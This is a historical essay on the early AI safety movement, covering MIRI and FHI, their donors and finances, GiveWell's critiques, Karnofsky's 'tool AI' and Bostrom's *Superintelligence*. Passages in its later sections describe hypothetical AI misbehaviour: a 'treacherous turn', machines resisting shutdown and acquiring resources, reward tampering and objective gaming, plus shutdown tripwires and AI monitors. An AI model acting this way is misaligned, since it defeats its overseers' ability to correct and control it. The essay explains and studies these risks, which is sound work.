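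Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, became the other important early donor. In December 2010 he and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, offered to match donations up to $125,000, as MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) explains. Tallinn thought people would hand control of history to machines within the century and would have only one chance to get it right. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, Evans and Thiel's foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

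Thiel also introduced the Institute to other wealthy people. At an event in late 2010 he presented eight organisations, including groups that wanted to cure ageing or build cities at sea. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people attended. Thiel's foundation promised to match up to $1,000 of each guest's gifts to each organisation, so the Institute could have received at most $200,000 in matching money.

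### The Singularity Summits

The Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, in cooperation with Kurzweil and Thiel. It held one every year until 2012, and admission was free until 2008. The Summit let people who had mostly known one another by email meet in person, and it introduced the subject to journalists who would not have read a mailing list.

The 2007 Summit lasted two days and cost about $102,000. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600, though another estimate is about 1,000. He opened his report for the libertarian magazine Reason by asking whether a superintelligence would keep people as pets or turn the Earth, people included, into material for computing. Omohundro spoke about the drives of self-improving machines at the same event, so at least some of the audience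 heard a reason a machine might do the latter.

In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Institute named three speakers who had gone on to produce important work related to its mission: Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller. Chalmers is the best example, since he presented his analysis of the intelligence explosion at the 2009 Summit before publishing it. Omohundro is a weaker example, because he had already worked out his main argument when he spoke.

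The Summit was a poor way to explain misaligned AI because speakers also covered brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine, and a visitor could easily leave more excited than worried. This breadth probably helped attract an audience, but it also led the public to associate the argument about machine goals with Kurzweil's forecasts. That association was one reason the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure people.

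The Summit's finances improved steadily. The Institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsors in 2008, and Reinhart found that the 2010 Summit made a surplus, though he had expected a loss.

### The theft of 2009

The Institute reported on its 2009 tax form that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. According to Rice's timeline, the theft was discovered by Amy Willey, who had arrived as an intern that September and noticed in November that the accounts did not add up. This account of the discovery relies on Willey's own telling. The Institute made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April.

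Willey later told Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the Institute's gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794. The theft came to nearly a fifth of a year's income. It was also embarrassing for an organisation that asked donors to trust its judgement about complicated risks.

The theft came up again in 2012, in the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. A participant in the board's discussion wrote that its members had expected donors to punish them for reporting the loss. They reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move through several charities before one is willing to prosecute. Another reader pointed out that the Institute had no outside audit. Muehlhauser, by then its director, answered that it was hiring a bookkeeper and could not afford an audit until the books were in better order. MIRI's published reports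 begin with an accountant's review for 2012, and full audits start with 2016.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005, as part of the Faculty of Philosophy and the university's new James Martin 21st Century School. James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and consulting about computers, had endowed the school to study the problems of the coming century. The institute's researchers held posts at a famous university, which the Singularity Institute could not offer. They could therefore publish in journals and advise governments without first having to establish their credentials.

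AI was a modest part of their early work. Between 2008 and 2010 they published 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters on subjects that included the ethics of human enhancement, biases in human judgement, and what we can infer from our existence as observers of the universe. Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu edited a book on enhancement in 2009. Only one of the more than twenty chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* is mainly about AI.

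The institute's early work had somewhat more to do with AI than a count of titles shows. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a long technical study of what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer, the route to machine intelligence that Hanson expected. General work on existential risk also applies to AI. Still, the institute did not start as an AI safety centre, and people who say it did are reading its later interests back into its first five years.

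The Oxford and Californian groups were always closely connected. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for Bostrom's book, one on AI and one on biased thinking about risk. Hanson was a research associate of the Oxford institute, which also sponsored the two blogs that did most to spread Yudkowsky's ideas.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky became its most prolific contributor. The summary of Rice's timeline credits Yudkowsky with founding the blog, but the detailed entries credit Hanson, so it is best to check such timelines against the original documents. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a site where any member could post. He completed his long series of essays, the "Sequences", that April.

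Most of the essays were about thinking in general. Yudkowsky wanted readers to hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and to revise them by the rules of probability. A problem from his 2003 introduction to the subject illustrates this. Suppose 1 per cent of women who have a routine scan have breast cancer. The scan is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer?

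Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 also test positive. So only 80 of the roughly 1,030 women with positive results have cancer, which is 7.8 per cent. Many people, including many doctors, guess near 80 per cent.

Readers who learned to distrust their first impressions in cases like this were more willing to do so with AI. One such impression is the feeling that a story sounds like science fiction, which is little evidence of whether the story is true. The same training helped people follow arguments about expected utility and stop imagining machines as people.

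The comparison with medicine also shows the limits of the method. Doctors know how common breast cancer is because they have examined many women, but nobody had a comparable figure for superintelligence. Two LessWrong readers could follow the rules of probability perfectly and still disagree about AI if they started with different guesses. If they started with the same guess, reasoning in the same style could make it feel better supported than it was.

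A common vocabulary had similar benefits and drawbacks. Members could refer to an earlier essay in a few words and go straight to the point in dispute, which helped amateurs such as Dai make real progress on decision theory. But an outsider who wanted to object might first have to read hundreds of posts, as Goertzel had found.

### Finding recruits

Since at least 2003, Yudkowsky had wanted to attract talented people by writing about rationality. The blogs did this far better than a book he had not yet finished. By August 2011, LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 20 places. In the *Strategic Plan*, the Singularity Institute called the people around the site "a critical source of funding and talent". It planned to recruit supporters there and keep the site active by publishing prominent posts.

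Some readers became colleagues through the Visiting Fellows programme, which the Institute started in 2009. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Anna Salamon invited anyone interested to send a quick email. The Institute would pay for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but nothing else. These terms suited students and people between jobs much better than established scientists with families.

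The Institute got some research from its new recruits. In 2009 its fellows presented four papers at two conferences on computing and philosophy, on subjects including arms control and the ethics of superintelligent machines. Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, wrote a mathematical paper on whether expected utility is well defined for an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis. Yudkowsky could not have produced this much alone, but most of it reached philosophers rather than the people building AI.

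In February 2010, Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry is a scientist. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across the organisation through the novel.

### GiveWell's questions

GiveWell's readers had begun to ask whether to give money to the Singularity Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer said everything he knew about the issue came from the two blogs and from conversations with Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, so even an outside evaluator had learned about the subject through the Institute's own circle.

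In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed several people, including Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme. One of the Institute's staff later complained that Murray did not understand its plans or finances. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Willey had corrected the notes before he published them. The figures are rough, but nobody seems to have offered better ones at the time.

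| Item | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Total spending | $500,000 a year |
| Income over the previous year | $500,000–700,000 |
| Of which from Thiel | $250,000 |
| Yudkowsky's salary | $80,000 |
| Vassar's salary | $60,000 |
| Willey's salary | $50,000 |
| Salamon's salary | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme | $15,000 a month |

Thiel supplied between 36 and 50 per cent of the Institute's income. Reinhart found that its savings would not have covered a full year, so it would have had to lay off staff if he had stopped giving. The four salaries were modest for the Bay Area and totalled $226,000. The fellows cost about $180,000 a year, though Murray said that the fellows programme had almost paid for itself through donations.

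Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a Friendly AI would be enormously beneficial if someone could build it first. But he doubted that the Institute's work would help. He didn't know enough about AI to trust his own judgement, so he looked at how better qualified people responded. Famous researchers mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and the people he knew who seemed best able to judge them shared his doubts. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few said they supported the Institute's mission or thought it could succeed.

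The Institute named Thiel and Tallinn as its most impressive supporters, and also mentioned a friend of the community who had joined a Google team working on AGI. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the Institute's ideas, and had found nobody. This was a weak answer to a question about experts, because Thiel and Tallinn were successful entrepreneurs and donors who did not do AI research. Tallinn's search is better evidence, although several days of conversation would not necessarily turn up the best objections.

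Karnofsky also wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, commercial products or publications in fields closer to AI than philosophy. He thought that if the staff had rare insight, they should be able to succeed at something many others had tried and failed to do. The Institute answered that it had changed direction several times. It said that Flare, for instance, might have become impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided he was solving the wrong problem. The Institute was also trying to publish more in academic journals.

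The two sides disagreed about patents and products. The Institute feared that anything generally useful for building AGI would also help careless developers. Karnofsky suggested working in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. In hindsight, the Institute's fear had some basis, because in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. But a policy of withholding results also made it impossible for outsiders to tell a group with dangerous insights from a group with none.

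Some of the Institute's admirers had told Karnofsky that its competence hardly mattered, because even a minute chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He called this a case of "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number so large that a simple expected utility calculation seems to favour paying. Karnofsky refused to reason about charities in this way, and the Institute said it did too.

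The Institute was not asking GiveWell to recommend it, and it had no immediate plans for more money. It thought a project to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky next spoke by phone with Tallinn and Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic. He and Tallinn then corresponded in May and June. Karnofsky published a much longer critique in 2012.

### Criticism of the community

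Karnofsky asked whether the Institute had the right people. More recent critics have asked how the community's membership and money affected its beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that several overlapping groups had merged into a single community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They studied career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

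Most of their evidence comes from after 2011, but the early history fits their description quite well. The same website taught people how to reason about AI, recruited them and raised money from them. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for a blog that Bostrom's institute sponsored, and Bostrom published Yudkowsky's chapters. Agreement within such a small circle was much weaker evidence than agreement among researchers who had never met would have been.

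The members were also very alike. When the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers in 2009, 160 of the 166 who replied were men. Such a group can still be right about how an optimising machine behaves, because that doesn't depend on who describes it. The lack of variety matters more for a proposal such as coherent extrapolated volition, which required guessing what the rest of humanity would want on reflection.

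The charge that the community was closed is only partly fair. The Institute debated Hanson in public, let GiveWell publish an unflattering interview, and employed Goertzel as director of research although he rejected its central claim. But publishing arguments does not ensure that independent people check them, and the lack of such checks remains a weakness of the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and Navaie was the only person assessing them.

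Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more sweeping criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, the Extropians, the Singularitarians and the rationalists of LessWrong. Gebru and Torres traced the wish to build AGI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the same discriminatory attitudes persist in the movements, and that people use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for the harm AI does now. They wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

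Transhumanism influenced the early field, including Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Fundraisers looked to transhumanists for support. A blogger who passed on one of the Institute's appeals in Discover's *Ends today. Last Chance to Contribute to 2010 Singularity Research Challenge!* (2010) explained that about a third of his readers were sympathetic to transhumanism. The Institute's founding aim also supports Gebru and Torres's claim that people who wanted to make AGI safe often began by wanting to build it.

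The link to eugenics is less useful for judging the arguments. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had objected in 2023 to an earlier version of the criticism, which they thought treated movements with very different politics as a conspiracy. Even if the history is accurate, disreputable origins do not make an argument false. Someone who rejects every transhumanist hope can still fear that a machine will pursue the wrong goal. Wiener described the danger of badly stated goals in 1960 without any help from transhumanists, and Posner reached a related worry with little.

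Donors' influence is harder to measure. Thiel cannot have inspired Yudkowsky's main conclusions, because Yudkowsky had reached them by 2003 and Thiel's first matching gift came at the end of 2005. But a donor who provides a third or more of an organisation's income can affect which ideas have full-time defenders. The Institute's staff doubted that governments could halt AI and wanted a small private team to solve the problem, a plan that a libertarian investor could easily support. People who favoured regulation or a slower pace had no comparable patron, so fewer people worked on their side of the argument.

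## How the concern gained standing after 2010

In 2010 few leading AI researchers took the danger of misaligned AI seriously in public. By 2015 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, had signed a letter asking for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want. Better arguments, better-placed advocates and rapid progress in machine learning all contributed to this change, and the order of events gives some idea of how much each mattered.

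### DeepMind

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former video game designer, spoke at the Singularity Summit about building AGI. He wanted to copy the brain's general methods of processing information, not its physical wiring. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis gave the talk mostly to meet Thiel, whom he wanted as an investor. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hassabis's company, DeepMind, went on to raise. Tallinn's fund invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

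DeepMind's investors did not necessarily fear AGI. Thiel, one of them, had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest worry was that the singularity would take too long.

Shane Legg, one of Hassabis's two cofounders, was much closer to the Singularity Institute's ideas. He had worked for Goertzel, and after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. According to a profile in TIME, he took this forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. TEDAI's *Shane Legg* records that his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. Legg gave a talk with the same title to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, thought the last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s,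 deserved the most attention. In a LessWrong interview in 2011, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century.

Legg expected AGI to be dangerous and helped found DeepMind to build it. He told job applicants about the risks to see how they reacted, and later led the company's technical work on AGI safety. The Singularity Institute had also started out aiming to build AGI and make it safe, but DeepMind had far more money and engineers.

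Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Citing an anonymous source, Hodson reports that as part of the deal the two companies signed an agreement giving an ethics board control over any AGI DeepMind might create. Neither company published the members' names, so outsiders could not judge whether the board would restrain Google. Even so, one of the world's largest companies had apparently agreed to plan for AGI when most AI researchers considered the subject fanciful.

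### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

The Singularity Institute's own reputation was still poor. In May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. Karnofsky considered reducing existential risk a promising cause, so the Institute could hardly dismiss him as someone who didn't take the subject seriously.

Karnofsky first argued that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute had a seemingly airtight argument that its machine was safe, and 100 of the world's best qualified people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The argument might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might have a flawed model of the world. Cryptographers still find such errors after decades of practice, and complicated plans usually fail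 when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had ignored a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" does the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He argued that a tool has no reason to deceive its user because it isn't trying to bring anything about, unlike a confined machine that is trying to get out. People could use a very capable tool to study how to build a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete.

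Karnofsky had developed this idea in an exchange with Tallinn published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn had wanted more research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it behaved abnormally. Karnofsky doubted the value of such early work. In 2012 he compared some of the Institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and estimated a greater than 90 per cent chance that its concept of Friendliness would prove irrelevant or unimportant. Together, his two estimates imply a less than 1 per cent chance that the theory would both matter and work.

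Yudkowsky replied that much software already acts without asking anyone. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He also thought people would struggle to specify what counts as a helpful answer. In a commenter's example that he cited, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. Other answers might be impossible to check, such as a DNA sequence that the machine predicts will cure cancer.

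A system administrator made a simpler objection in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Once one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible.

AI companies have since done much the same thing. Early chatbots only returned text, but developers then let their models run code and use websites, because an assistant that finishes a job is worth more than one that describes how to do it. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain an advantage over rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, and that security measures would be more useful. He underestimated how ordinary the decision to build agents would seem. His prediction that people would learn about safety by experimenting with real systems was more accurate.

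### A new name and a turn to mathematics

Karnofsky's criticisms of the Institute as an organisation were harder to answer. He cited the 2009 theft, the small number of publications, and the lack of impressive supporters who clearly agreed with its views. He had watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak and suspected that neither agreed with those views.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted that most of the complaints were either correct or not yet answered clearly in writing. He said in the comments that when he took over and phoned its advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted he had lacked the ability to run the organisation. Muehlhauser had begun making changes before May 2012, so Karnofsky's critique was not their only cause.

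Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) promised most of the proceeds to a fund for a "Friendly AI team". The Institute had already passed its training in rationality to a new group, the Center for Applied Rationality. On 30 January 2013, the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. According to MIRI (2013), it chose such a general name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

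That research had started with a workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI (2013) lists four participants: Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google, and Paul Christiano, a student at Berkeley. They worked on how a system can reason about itself. Logicians had known since the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal system cannot consistently define truth for its own sentences. The four found that a system can come much closer to doing this by using probabilities.

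Suppose a sentence S states, "The system gives S a probability below 50 per cent." If the system gave S less than 50 per cent and knew this, it would have to give S 100 per cent, because S would be true. If it gave S more than 50 per cent, it would have to give S zero, because S would be false. The only consistent choice is exactly 50 per cent. The system avoids a contradiction because it can know its own probabilities only to within a margin of error, though the margin can be as small as anyone likes.

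This was real mathematics, but it did not show how a machine could safely approve its own successor. According to Open Philanthropy's notes (2013), Christiano was still developing the result in October 2013, and Yudkowsky wanted to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible so that others could work on them.

Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, reviewed MIRI's later papers in 2016, when Karnofsky was its executive director. Its advisers compared them to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly to recognise that it had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention.

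### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In July 2014 Oxford University Press, a leading academic publisher, released Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book put the whole argument in one place, which Goertzel had complained in 2010 that nobody had done. Much of it was familiar to readers of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's earlier papers, including the examples of a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to settle a mathematical question and a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom also examined ways to control a superintelligent machine and named the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops behaving well once it is strong enough.

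The book became a bestseller. In August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The textbook author Stuart Russell, who had the standing as an AI researcher that Musk lacked, now argued publicly that a machine could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen objective.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes a search for good arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. GiveWell considered an online discussion of the book at Edge.org broadly representative of the sceptics and found their arguments largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many of these arguments attacked a different idea, that conscious machines would act out of negative emotions. GiveWell was not wholly independent, because Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work there as an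 analyst.

GiveWell had its own doubts about the danger. It reasoned that AI might pass human level slowly, since chess programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also thought a machine with a bad goal might set its own reward to the maximum and do nothing else. GiveWell thought these doubts left the danger uncertain but not negligible, and it favoured preparing because the stakes were so high.

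### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the institute the year before. The conference brought AI researchers together with people who had worried about superintelligence for years. An open letter followed, recommending more research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

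Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so his gift would have covered both for five years. In July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants totalling about $7 million. Researchers at ordinary universities could now get money for this work without joining an organisation their colleagues distrusted.

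By the time Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research that the letter supported, it had more than 8,000 signatures. They kept many ideas from the 2000s but described them in terms familiar to engineers:

| Idea from the 2000s | Its place in the research priorities |
|---|---|
| A machine may do what its makers specified but not what they wanted | Central, under the heading "validity" |
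| A machine with almost any goal may resist shutdown and acquire resources | Kept, with a call for "corrigible" systems that accept correction |
| A machine must keep its goals while rewriting itself | Kept, as a problem in proving software correct |
| People might confine a dangerous machine | Kept, as a problem in computer security |
| Machines may improve themselves explosively | Kept as a possibility to study, alongside the 2009 panel's scepticism |
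| AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition | Not mentioned by name |
| A small team should build the first superintelligence | Dropped |
| People should give up the most dangerous technologies | Mostly dropped, though a ban on autonomous weapons is discussed |

Russell and colleagues illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can dump out the dirt it has collected and clean it up again, endlessly. Its owner should have asked for a clean floor. The mistake is the same as in Wiener's bottle factory, but readers can understand it without imagining a superintelligence.

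One of their suggestions was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. Suppose a driver regularly pays £3 to use a toll road that saves 20 minutes. If she is choosing sensibly, she values her time at at least £9 an hour. But if she takes the road only out of habit, the machine will draw the wrong conclusion. The method is far more modest than predicting what all humanity would want on reflection, and researchers could start testing it on simple problems right away.

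The priorities also covered unemployment, privacy, the legal liability of driverless cars, and autonomous weapons, which made the programme useful even to researchers who thought superintelligence was centuries away. For the longer-term work, Russell and colleagues asked readers to accept only that the chance of very capable AI was not negligible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

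The programme was so broad that the signatures are hard to interpret. The letter did not mention extinction, and someone could sign it because of driverless cars. GiveWell was unsure how many signers meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. It also saw any who did not as a concern, because the people best able to examine the danger might not be thinking about it.

### Why researchers changed their minds

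Bart Selman, who had cochaired the sceptical 2009 panel, described the change in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a 2015 talk. According to Selman, the panel had seen no great urgency, and the warnings, which came from outside AI, had struck researchers as alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of those researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

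He thought the main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on programs for planning, reasoning and learning from rewards, and had assumed that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Selman said that even the car that won the 2005 desert race drove "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could combine it with those techniques.

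Events support his account. In 2012 a neural network misidentified about 15 per cent of the pictures in a major image-recognition contest, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. In 2013 DeepMind showed a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images, and Google bought the company soon afterwards. Selman noted that the central ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more data and computing power. Many researchers had moved on to other methods and did not expect the advance.

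Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had published most of their arguments by 2008 without persuading the panel, so better arguments cannot explain why the concern gained standing after 2010. Bostrom's book made the case easier to find and to take seriously, but when it appeared, researchers already had a new reason to think that very capable AI might arrive in their lifetimes.

The arguments had more effect on what people worried about. Someone impressed by a program that recognises pictures might fear only for jobs or privacy. Russell and Musk could describe a specific danger because earlier writers had already explained how a capable machine could pursue the wrong goal.

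The advocates' standing also mattered. Selman's remark about warnings from outside suggests that researchers had judged the argument partly by who was making it. Open Philanthropy likewise believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive, or afraid of being associated with it. Russell did not have this problem. But advances in machine learning also helped get these advocates heard, so their standing was not an entirely separate cause. Of the three causes, progress in machine learning probably did most to change researchers' minds.

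Selman found no agreement about what to do. Physical containment had helped the biologists of 1975, but AI researchers had no equivalent. He thought they might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a second AI that monitors the first.

### What became of the founders' institutions

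As the subject gained acceptance, the two organisations that had done most to develop it lost their central place. The Future of Humanity Institute was well funded in 2018, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million. But from 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising funds, and Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

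MIRI survives, but it has largely given up hope that technical research will succeed in time. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research and made its main objective an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

Much of the influence passed to companies. Musk feared what Google might do with DeepMind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the period with Musk's birthday party in July 2015, which Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, attended. That December Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk, joined OpenAI and then left to cofound Anthropic in 2021, largely over concerns about safety. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who took the danger seriously, and all three have intensified the race to build AGI.

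In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg and Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They did not share MIRI's view of what to do about the risk. Legg told TIME that year that he saw a 70 per cent chance that the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended would be solved by 2028, and his company kept trying to build AGI. By 2026 the worry had spread well beyond the founders. 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that the world could not yet slow AI development deliberately, and their companies were still developing AI.
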